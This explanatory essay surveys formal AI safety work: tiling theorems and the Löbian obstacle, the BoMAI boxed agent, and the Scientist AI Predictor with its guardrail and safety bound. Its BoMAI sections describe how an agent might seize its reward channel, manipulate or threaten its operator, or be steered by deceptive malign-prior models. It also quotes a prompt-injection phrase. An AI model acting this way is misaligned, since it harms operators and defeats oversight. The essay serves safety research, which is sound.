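if κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

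Suppose the reservoir AI plans to hand control to a successor after one step. The successor will act only on proofs that the dam is safe for κ steps. From this, the AI's axioms let it conclude only that the dam will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. But the AI can check the one step before the handover directly, so it can show that the dam is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps, which meets its own standard. The successor can approve another successor in the same way.

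One can see from outside T(κ) why the axioms are safe. If κ is 0, they require nothing new, so everything T(κ) proves is true. The axioms are therefore true when κ is 1, so everything T(κ) proves is true in that case too, and so on for every whole number.

The AI can't complete this last argument within T(κ), because that would amount to proving the theory's soundness, so it only ever has a guarantee for κ steps. A bigger problem in practice is that every action still needs a proof. A real reservoir depends on rain, so usually the most anyone can prove is that a flood is unlikely.

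### Reasoning with probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that probabilistic agents might have an easier time tiling, though he did not show that they would tile.

In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way to let a system reason about its own probabilities without contradiction. If P(φ) is the probability that the system gives to a statement φ, they required that

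if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In other words, the system is certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect.

The system must give a probability of exactly 0.5 to the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If it gave 0.4, it would be certain that the probability was below 0.5, and so would have to be certain of the sentence. If it gave 0.6, it would be certain that the sentence was false. At 0.5, the system avoids a contradiction because it is unsure whether its probability is exactly 0.5 or very slightly less.

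Christiano and his co-authors proved that a consistent set of probabilities with this property exists, but they did not provide a practical way to calculate one. Demski and colleagues say that even a tiling theorem built on this framework would remain somewhat unrealistic. A system can also know its own probabilities almost exactly without any reason to think they are good.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does give a system such a reason. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a fast enough strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept being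 wrong in the same way, some trader could exploit the pattern, so such errors have to become rare.

A logical inductor comes to expect its later beliefs to be accurate. It also becomes confident that its axioms won't lead to a contradiction in any proof up to a given length. It can hold this belief without a proof, roughly as mathematicians do.

A logical inductor's guarantees apply only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to compute much. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't specify how to choose actions, which an agent must do when deciding whether to modify itself.

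### A tiling theorem for agents that weigh outcomes

Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem for agents that choose whatever action they expect to be best. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not want to modify the other.

An agent's decision rule can give it a reason to want to modify itself. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent following the usual decision theories would refuse. An agent that foresees this before the flip would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

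Updateless decision theory avoids this. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin landed. It pays the $10 anyway, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

The theorem says that, under several assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Suppose the reservoir AI could edit its code to make sure it opens the gates whenever the water reaches a certain mark. The argument goes roughly like this:

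1. Making the edit is worth exactly as much as not making it and later opening the gates at that mark anyway.
2. That is worth no more than choosing the best action now and the best action later.
3. The agent expects its own decision procedure to do as well later as the best action would.
4. So the edit is worth no more than the best action now that leaves the code alone.

The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only how it will decide.

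The first step fails if somebody rewards or punishes the agent for its code instead of its behaviour. The theorem also excludes cases where the agent coordinates badly with itself. Suppose it has to choose between two buttons twice, and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, even though it would have been better off with an edit that made it press green.

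The third step is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They allow only edits that fix the agent's response to a single situation, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer an edit might still make it if it is indifferent.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, tries to remove the assumption that the agent knows its future performance so well. If the agent misjudges the quality of its later choices by at most ε, then a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most the same ε. For an agent that learns with a form of logical induction, the paper shows that the advantage of self-modification, averaged over many rounds, shrinks to zero.

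This brings the theorem closer to agents that people could build, but an average can hide rare exceptions. The agent might strongly prefer to modify itself in rounds 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the average would still go to zero. If one of those modifications permanently removed a safeguard, later rounds would not restore it. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

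### Systems that don't approve successors

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is never to approve a successor. A theory generator that only outputs proofs doesn't have to decide whether to trust a new version of itself, and neither does the known-algorithm agent that Yudkowsky proposed.

The owners might still ask the generator for a proof that a more powerful AI is safe. If that AI acts only on proofs in T₀, the generator's argument has to rely on T₀ being sound. The owners can let the generator work in T₁, where it can use the soundness of T₀. They already believe that T₀ is sound, or they wouldn't have let the powerful AI use it.

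Trust runs out only over a long chain of successors, so a single proof about one fixed AI avoids this problem. But if the powerful AI will rewrite itself, the generator has to prove something about the whole chain. The powerful AI would face the Löbian obstacle each time it rewrote itself, and a proof by the generator would not remove it.

Another option is to let the AI change only part of itself. For example, the part that suggests actions could change freely, while a checker that the AI can't change rejects any action that lacks a proof. People would have to trust the checker, but the AI would not have to prove that the checker was sound. This works less well for an AI that weighs probabilities, because new facts can make an action that seemed very likely to be safe seem less so, while a proof remains valid.

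### Limits on the length of proofs

Real computers can't search through infinitely many proofs, so perhaps an AI needs to trust only the proofs short enough for its successor to find. *Proving Peano Arithmetic Partially Consistent* (2017) notes that Peano arithmetic can prove, for any fixed length, that no proof of that length leads to a contradiction. In principle, this could be done by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, making this method hopeless even for proofs of a few hundred characters.

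There are much shorter ways to do it. Pudlák (2016) recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether a theory T could prove its own consistency up to length n in a proof whose length is only polynomial in n. It can, and for theories with a finite list of axioms and suitable rules, the proof's length can grow in proportion to n. The same method can show that a statement is true if it has a proof of at most n characters.

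This could be useful to an AI that remembers proving something but has lost the proof. If it knows that the proof had at most a million characters, it can recover the result by proving that proofs up to that length are reliable. The new proof might not be shorter than the lost one, but the AI would know how to write it and wouldn't have to search for it.

Critch's result seems to point the other way. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on length that grows fast enough, which in practice can be quite slowly. If T proves, for all k at once, that

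if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true,

then T proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k.

He applies it to two programs that play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other will cooperate. If k is large enough, both cooperate. A short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds, and the theorem then implies that such a proof exists. This is hard to see because it seems that neither program can go first, so both would find no proof and defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all initially gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Both programs always halt, so a time limit evidently doesn't make Löb's theorem irrelevant.

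The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of proof. The proofs Pudlák discusses establish consistency for one value of n at a time, and they get longer as n grows. Critch's theorem is about a single proof that covers every k. Applying such a proof to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes only about as many characters as k has digits.

This difference in length matters because the argument behind Löb's theorem uses T's trust in short proofs to construct a new proof, then applies the same trust to that new proof. If trusting proofs of a million characters takes only a few dozen characters, the new proof is short enough for the trust to cover, and the argument works. If it takes about a million characters, the new proof can be too long, in which case the argument fails.

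An AI with a limit on proof length can therefore trust a successor to some extent, but the chain of trusted successors may still end. Suppose that approving a successor takes a proof ten times as long as any the successor may use. An AI limited to a trillion characters could approve a successor limited to 100 billion, which could approve one limited to 10 billion, and after 12 generations the limit would be a single character. The known results don't show that the factor must be ten, or even greater than one. According to Pudlák, the best lower bound for one common kind of proof system grows like n/(log n)², which is slower than n.

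Approving a successor with stronger axioms probably requires much longer proofs. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory is sufficiently weaker than T, the length of its proofs that T has no contradiction of length n or less can't be bounded by a polynomial in n. Proving this would be very hard, because it would settle whether P equals NP. If he's right, a limit on proof length would let an AI approve a faster successor much more easily than one with stronger axioms.

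### Whether self-improvement would proceed by proof

Critics of the research on tiling doubt that real AI systems will improve themselves by proving theorems. One compared self-improvement to the growth of the Chinese economy, and to a chess program that adjusts how it values positions based on which games it wins. Neither involves a proof that the next version will be better. The critic expected the first AGI to have many specialised parts, somewhat like a human brain, and no mathematically defined goal. The critic also thought that so many designs were possible that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant, and that researchers should wait until they knew more about what AGI would look like.

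Defenders replied that research on a hard problem has to start with some definite model, even a wrong one, so that researchers can say exactly what it fails to do. They did not claim that the logical agents of 2013 were a blueprint for AGI, and they acknowledged that the results would not carry over directly to agents that use probabilities. They added that they would also be interested if somebody showed how an economy could build another economy while preserving what it ultimately valued.

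So far, the critics have been right about how AI systems improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, and AI companies judge new models mainly by testing them. The defenders' approach has also had some success, since the 2025 theorem covers the probabilistic agents that the earlier work could not handle. But the theorem still concerns idealised agents, and nobody has applied it to a neural network.

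Tests are good at showing that a new version is more capable but much worse at ruling out rare disasters. If an edit causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a test of 1,000 decisions will miss it about 90% of the time. A proof could rule out the disaster entirely if somebody can specify it, and AI has made long proofs far easier to produce than they were in 2013.

Better theorem provers don't remove the Löbian obstacle, though, because it doesn't come from a lack of skill or computing power. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that computers should run only programs with proofs of safety. People could enforce this rule with a fixed checker and fixed axioms that they trust for their own reasons. The obstacle would matter if the AI were allowed to replace the checker or strengthen the axioms, because the AI would have to justify the change using the axioms it already had.

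## A safety theorem for a general agent with a short horizon

The agents in the tiling research can rewrite themselves, which makes their safety hard to prove. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a safety theorem about an agent that can learn almost any task but whose code is fixed. They limited where the agent's actions can have effects and how far ahead it plans, but did not limit its knowledge.

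The agent learns by reinforcement: it receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to choose those that bring more. A powerful agent of this kind has a reason to seize control of whatever produces the reward, because it could then give itself the maximum indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues expect AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, to do this eventually. They call their own design BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence".

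### The room and the episode

BoMAI works in episodes:

1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer. The door locks, and an episode of m steps begins.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves. Every remaining step gets a reward of 0.
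4. The operator leaves. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

In each episode, BoMAI tries to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m

where the r's are the rewards in that episode. It gives no weight to rewards in later ones.

Suppose a cancer researcher enters the room to ask BoMAI for a research proposal. BoMAI could try to persuade her to rent a data centre for it afterwards. But she can't do that until she has opened the door, and by then BoMAI can no longer earn any of the rewards it counts. The plan would gain BoMAI nothing, and if she left early to carry it out, BoMAI would lose the rewards for the remaining steps. BoMAI still has a reason to gain influence inside the room, including over the researcher.

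Safety requires both the room and the short horizon. An agent with an internet connection might take over its reward channel within a single episode, and an agent that cared about later episodes could use the operator's actions outside the room to raise its future rewards.

### Doing as well as a human mentor

An agent that did nothing would be safe too, so Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI becomes competent. BoMAI starts with a very large set of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from actions, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. In most episodes it plans with the most probable model.

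In the other episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions and BoMAI learns from the results. Cohen explained why in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a LessWrong post about a 2019 draft. An agent that explored by itself and was curious enough to learn everything would have to try killing everyone, in case that turned out to be a cheat code.

The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

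p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is how much BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode and η is a constant. The first theorem is that the expected value of p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … is finite. In any episode, BoMAI can expect to learn at least p × IG, which is at least p²/η. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the sum can't grow forever.

It follows that p shrinks towards 0, but the agent might never stop calling the mentor. If p were 1/i in episode i, the sum of its squares would be finite, but the sum of p itself, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, would grow without limit, so the agent would keep calling the mentor at longer and longer intervals.

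The main performance theorem compares the expected reward per episode under BoMAI, V_B, with what the mentor would earn, V_h. With probability 1,

lim inf (V_B − V_h) ≥ 0

as the number of episodes grows. In the long run, then, BoMAI does at least about as well as the mentor. Its predictions become accurate both for its own plans and for the mentor's behaviour, and it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Since it could always copy the mentor, it has no reason to settle for less. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it would do far better than any human, but they haven't proved this.

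These theorems assume that BoMAI's set of models includes a true model of the world. The set must therefore include simulations of the whole world, so no real computer could run the algorithm.

### Two explanations of the same reward

The room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. In one possible world model, the reward is the number that the operator types, and in another it is the number that a certain memory cell will contain a year later. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, the two models have made identical predictions in every episode, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which one is right.

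An agent that planned with the second model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changed the cell. In a later forum comment, Cohen argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably need to test rival models of which events lead to their reward.

Because the evidence can't decide, the prior has to, meaning the probabilities that BoMAI assigns before it has seen anything. Each world model is a program with two phases. During an episode it can use only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't output predictions. Its prior weight is proportional to

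β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory during an episode start at a disadvantage.

The first model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends and then update it when memory use isn't penalized. During the episode, the second has to work out what the operator will do after leaving and how that will affect the cell, which should take extra memory. Twenty extra cells make a model about a million times less probable if β is 1/2, and 10²⁰ times less probable if β is 1/10.

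### The theorem about ambition

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the episode's own actions caused. They assume that any model that isn't benign, but predicts accurately enough, needs more memory during an episode than a true model does. They then prove that

P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

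The proof combines three facts:

1. The model that BoMAI plans with eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour as accurately as anyone could ask.
2. If β is small enough, then very probably there comes a time after which BoMAI never again plans with a model that needs more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, a model that isn't benign is either too inaccurate or too large, so BoMAI eventually stops using such models.

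An agent that plans with a benign model sees no advantage in changing the outside world, and the paper calls such an agent unambitious.

The assumption about memory causes most of the difficulty. Keeping track of a room and a city plausibly takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone, but the evidence is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at ten simulated control tasks and found the smallest neural network that performed better than the median on each. The widest layer of that network had 20 units for a car on a hill, which has two variables, and 1,600 for a walking robot, which has 24.

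That fits the assumption, but an easier version of the robot task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400 units, so difficulty evidently matters as well as size. The networks also chose actions, whereas the assumption concerns programs that make predictions. The authors present the comparison only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

### Before the limit

"Asymptotically" in the 2020 title means the guarantee holds eventually. Nobody has calculated how many episodes that takes. Until then, BoMAI might plan with a model that isn't benign, and one such episode could do irreversible harm. The theorem also doesn't establish how small β has to be. A smaller β makes eventual safety more likely, but presumably BoMAI would then need more evidence before it accepted a model large enough to describe a room with a person in it.

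Cohen and colleagues give an argument, which they admit is hand-waving, that BoMAI should behave well from early on. BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, particularly if the mentor demonstrates this. It never sees the outside world directly, so it should learn this well before it can make elaborate plans about what lies outside. The argument doesn't rule out the memory-cell model, which fits everything BoMAI would have seen when the door opened.

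Paul Christiano, commenting on the draft, thought safety in the limit was easier to get than the paper implied, provided nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. As the discussion explained, a bad model loses probability whenever it leads BoMAI to act on a false prediction, so it can mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times, whatever the prior. Cohen answered that he wanted BoMAI to reject tampering without having to try it first. That is a better goal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

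Cohen paid $365 in prizes for comments, and the largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for a stranger objection. The simplest program that predicts the operator well might simulate another universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and learn to predict ours. They could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then alter a prediction to influence our world. This is a more elaborate form of Yudkowsky's worry that a predictor might find a program containing a self-improving AI. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes the same argument about the Solomonoff prior, which covers all possible programs.

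Cohen replied that a program that only predicts should be simpler than one that predicts and later cheats. Still, he once guessed there was a one in five chance that such beings would control the draft's predictions for a time. The draft penalised slow programs, and the published version penalises memory use instead. A program that simulates a civilisation during an episode would therefore be heavily penalised, but it could apparently run the simulation between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised. The theorem still holds because beings who cheat lose probability, but they might need to cheat only once. The dispute has continued, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its writer's partial shift from scepticism towards accepting the argument.

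### What the room has to guarantee

The proof assumes that no information leaves the room during an episode and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues propose a design for the room they think a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, out of reach, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside.

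The design assumes that information can travel only through vibrations, pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves, and that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with their body and clothes. The hardest part is the solid structure supporting the glass box, since it can carry vibrations. The paper suggests cancelling these and masking what remains with random noise, but leaves the engineering unsolved.

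One commenter on the draft would not trust any such box to contain a superintelligent AI, because the AI might understand physics better than its builders. Cohen thought it extremely likely that his list of channels was complete. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that the room works.

### Answers that convince the operator

BoMAI gets its reward for convincing the operator, which isn't always the same as being right. Wei Dai gave the example of a patient who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI would earn more reward by answering no, because the episode and its rewards end if the patient leaves for the hospital. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving.

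BoMAI might also manipulate the operator directly. Another commenter concluded that it would never solve a problem harder than hacking its operator. Cohen expected hacking to be difficult compared with most tasks. If it wasn't, he thought people could safely improve the set-up by trial and error, for example by adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Wei Dai objected that repeated attempts would also give BoMAI more chances to hit on a catastrophic form of manipulation, such as a harmful idea so persuasive that the operator spreads it afterwards. BoMAI would have no reason to seek or avoid that outcome.

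BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that only the operator could carry out the threat, knowingly or not, so the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good defence if the operator notices the threat, but it means discarding everything else the episode produced.

These problems are smaller for a theory generator in mathematics, where a proof checker could assign the reward. They remain serious in physics, where an experiment usually must happen after the operator leaves.

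### Later versions

The 2021 version specifies the prior completely and counts a program's internal states as memory. This appears to close a loophole that would have let a program avoid the penalty by storing information in its states instead of its memory cells. The safety theorem is still asymptotic and still needs the assumption about memory.

Cohen and colleagues also suggest two ways to get answers that are true as well as convincing. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces rewards with a score for how well the agent's text helps the operator predict real events. If the operator gives an event a probability of q, the score is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Neither method comes with a proof that the answers will be true.

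In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter instead describe an idealised agent that plans for bad outcomes and still at least matches its mentor. It avoids causing any unprecedented event of a given complexity, with a probability that its designers can set as high as they like. Nobody has to define which events are bad, and the guarantee doesn't depend on a sealed room. However, the agent is practical only with a very simple set of world models, and a rule against causing anything unprecedented could hinder a machine meant to make discoveries.

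### Whether BoMAI could modify itself

The theorem about ambition doesn't cover self-modification. BoMAI can't edit its own code, because it can only print text and the operator can't reach the computer. But it keeps what it learns from one episode to the next, so it can become far more capable without changing its algorithm.

BoMAI also has little reason to create a successor. One commenter asked whether it might create an agent that makes decisions differently, since agents that follow the usual decision theories sometimes have reason to. The reply was that an operator would have to leave the room to build one, which would end the episode. A new agent could help BoMAI only if it could somehow run inside the room.

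But people can still build things from what BoMAI tells them. When asked how he would use it, Cohen said he would ask how to make a safe AGI without BoMAI's restrictions, then ask in the next episode why that design would fail. An AGI built from BoMAI's answers would not be confined to the room, and the theorem would not cover it.

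## Scientist AI and its safety bound

BoMAI pursues a goal, and its safety depends on a sealed room that makes the outside world useless for reaching that goal. In *AI Scientists* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern neural networks, instead proposed an AI that has no goals and only generates theories. He compared it to a physicist who reads everything, including other people's experimental results, but never does an experiment. He argued that if a system can be useful without acting in the world, people don't have to work out how to give it the right goals.

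This is very close to the theory generator in the original forum comment, except that Bengio's system would also learn about subjects far beyond mathematics and physics, such as medicine, law and human behaviour. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call an AI an agent to the extent that it has affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and they argue that removing any one of these greatly reduces the danger. They accept such broad knowledge because they want to limit affordances and goal-directedness while keeping as much intelligence as possible. They work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to build such a system.

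The name Scientist AI comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025). Michael Cohen also designed BoMAI. The paper describes three intended uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking what AI agents propose to do before they do it, and helping people build more intelligent AI safely.

### Averaging over theories

Bengio starts from the fact that many theories can fit the same data. Suppose doctors have tested a drug only on young people. One theory is that the drug is safe for everybody, and another is that it kills half of the old people who take it. Bayes' rule gives each theory a probability:

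P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

Here P(theory) is the prior, which is higher for simpler theories, and P(data | theory) measures how well the theory explains the data. The result is called the posterior.

Suppose the posterior is 98% for the harmless theory and 2% for the other. A system that adopted the more probable theory would call the drug safe for an 80-year-old. A system that averaged over both would put the chance of death at 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. If its owners had told it to reject anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, it would reject the drug. Bengio calls this epistemic humility, and he worries that current AI systems may rely on a single theory without anyone noticing.

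Nobody can list every possible theory, so Bengio proposed training neural networks to approximate the calculation. In his 2023 post, one network, the "AI Scientist", produces theories in proportion to their posterior probability. A second, the "AI Agent", learns from the first to answer questions. He called it an agent because people could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on its answers. He considered the AI Scientist safer.

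By 2026 the question-answering network had become the centre of the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Predictor. Given a statement y and context x, it outputs a probability Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior. Bengio had earlier given nearly the same job to the less safe network. The Predictor is more limited because it outputs only a number and can't write a plan, but a person can still ask it about one plan after another.

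### What people say and what is true

Most text is a poor guide to the world because people write to persuade, entertain or deceive. An AI that learns to continue such text learns to imitate these purposes as well. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is true. The sentence

"Our product is safe."

becomes

"Company A stated on 3 March that its product is safe."

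The original sentence may be false, but the rewritten one is true if the company made the statement. The Predictor still has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start to repeat them. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make such claims.

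Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded without a speaker. Questions about facts also omit the speaker, so a user asks about the product with "the product is safe" and about the company with "Company A will say that the product is safe". Contextualization might also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command to an AI in a web page. The Predictor would receive "the page contained the words 'ignore previous instructions'", which is a fact about the page and not a command.

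Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but not how to achieve it. Somebody has to decide which records count as measurements, and a mistake there would lead the system to treat a false claim as fact. When in doubt, Bengio and colleagues recommend treating nearly everything as a claim.

The Predictor may get so few plain facts outside science that it never learns what the plain form means. It might then answer "is the product safe?" with the probability that people would say it is. To prevent this, the design requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible cause whenever somebody has said X. A single fact, such as a drug's real effect, can explain what hundreds of doctors, patients and journalists wrote about it, so such facts should be useful to the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing. They suggest checking,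 for example, whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

### The Explainer and the guardrail

The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can use a network called the Explainer, which suggests hidden causes and intermediate steps. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch. The Predictor then estimates the probability that each step is right, and the probability that the conjecture is true if the steps hold. The system tries several suggestions and averages the results.

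In the 2025 design, a separate world model generates causal theories, which describe what depends on what. A barometer falls before a storm, for example, but pushing its needle down doesn't bring rain. In the 2026 design, the Explainer makes explicit parts of such a theory that would otherwise stay implicit in the Predictor.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer can be creative and even misleading, because the Predictor evaluates everything it suggests. They compare the two networks to an untrusted prover and its proof checker. But a proof checker follows a few fixed rules, whereas the Predictor is a large neural network that has learned from data how to evaluate suggestions, and nothing in the system corrects it if it evaluates them badly.

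People would use the Predictor through ordinary software that Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor whether releasing it would make some harmful event H more likely. This check is the guardrail. It withholds an answer q if

log odds(H if the system answers q) − log odds(H if it gives no answer) ≥ α

where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and α is a threshold that people choose. If an answer would raise the chance of H from 0.1% to 0.2%, the odds roughly double and the difference is about 0.69. A guardrail with α = 0.1 would withhold it.

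The same check can supervise an AI agent. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) use the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the weakness it targets, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software would compare these estimates with fixed limits. Like the output filter for programs that always halt, the guardrail works best when doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that other cases need a separate analysis.

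### Training without feedback from outcomes

AI companies train their assistants partly by rewarding answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this makes the models "care" about the effects of what they write, which leads to flattery and to goals that nobody intended.

The Predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor for the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes. Suppose a company publishes an AI's share-price forecasts and rewards the AI whenever one comes true. A version whose forecasts moved prices towards the predicted values would receive more reward than one that only predicted prices accurately, so training would favour influencing the market.

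Something similar can happen without any reward. If the company released five versions of its forecaster and kept the one with the best record, it might keep the one that had moved the market most. Consequence-invariance rules this out too, because it requires developers to choose between versions by how well they fit a fixed set of data.

The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it for a probability that the data don't support, but not for an answer that would lead to a bad outcome. People can observe what its answers led to and add those observations to the data for a new version. Some selection by outcome probably remains, because people are more likely to keep funding a design if earlier versions turned out well.

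Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answers after any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged.

In the paper's example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor outputs a chance that the next step will be to the right, and that becomes the actual chance. To steer the counter to 10, the Predictor would have to output high numbers everywhere below 10 and low numbers everywhere above it. But swapping left and right is one of the permitted relabellings, so if the Predictor outputs 70% when the counter is at 5, it has to output 30% when the counter is at −5, which pushes the counter away from 10.

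The Predictor could still steer the counter towards 0, because pushing right from −5 and pushing left from 5 are mirror images. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They also consider the mathematical condition hard to test from a Predictor's behaviour.

### The bound

A network with random weights has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal takes many coordinated choices. The exact posterior has no goals either, since the data and the prior determine all its answers. But training has to turn the random network into an approximation of the posterior, and it might produce a Predictor with a hidden goal along the way. The 2026 theorem limits the probability that this happens.

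It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the log odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with never answering. This limit applies to all the answers together, unlike α, which applies to a single answer. Training involves chance, such as in the initial weights and the order of the examples, so we can speak of the probability that it produces a dangerous Predictor.

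The theorem also uses the loss, a number that measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. One can sort all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands with nearly the same loss. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band.

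The theorem (number 5.26 in the paper) is that at every step of training,

P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short:

1. Before training, at most a fraction R_shell of each band is dangerous.
2. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so at most C_bad × R_shell of each band is dangerous afterwards.
3. Training may move Predictors from one band to another, but if the limit holds in every band, it also holds for all of them together.

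Suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. The bound is then 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If training can make them a billion times more common, the bound is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1. The theorem holds in both cases because it requires only that C_bad is finite. Whether Scientist AI is safe depends on the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous and how much training can increase it, and nobody has measured either.

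### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

A Predictor usually has to underestimate the danger many times to cause a serious harm that the guardrail checks for. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this would take 100 bad replies to each user, and the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

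They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's mistakes are often related. If a Predictor wrongly believed that making users emotionally dependent is harmless, that one belief could lead it to let all 10,000 replies through. If one Predictor in 100 had the belief, about one in 100 would be dangerous. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, strengthening one pattern of activity changed a model's answers on many subjects, which shows that a network can go wrong in this way. But those models had learned from ordinary human text, which contextualization is meant to improve on, so the experiments don't show how common such errors would be in a Predictor.

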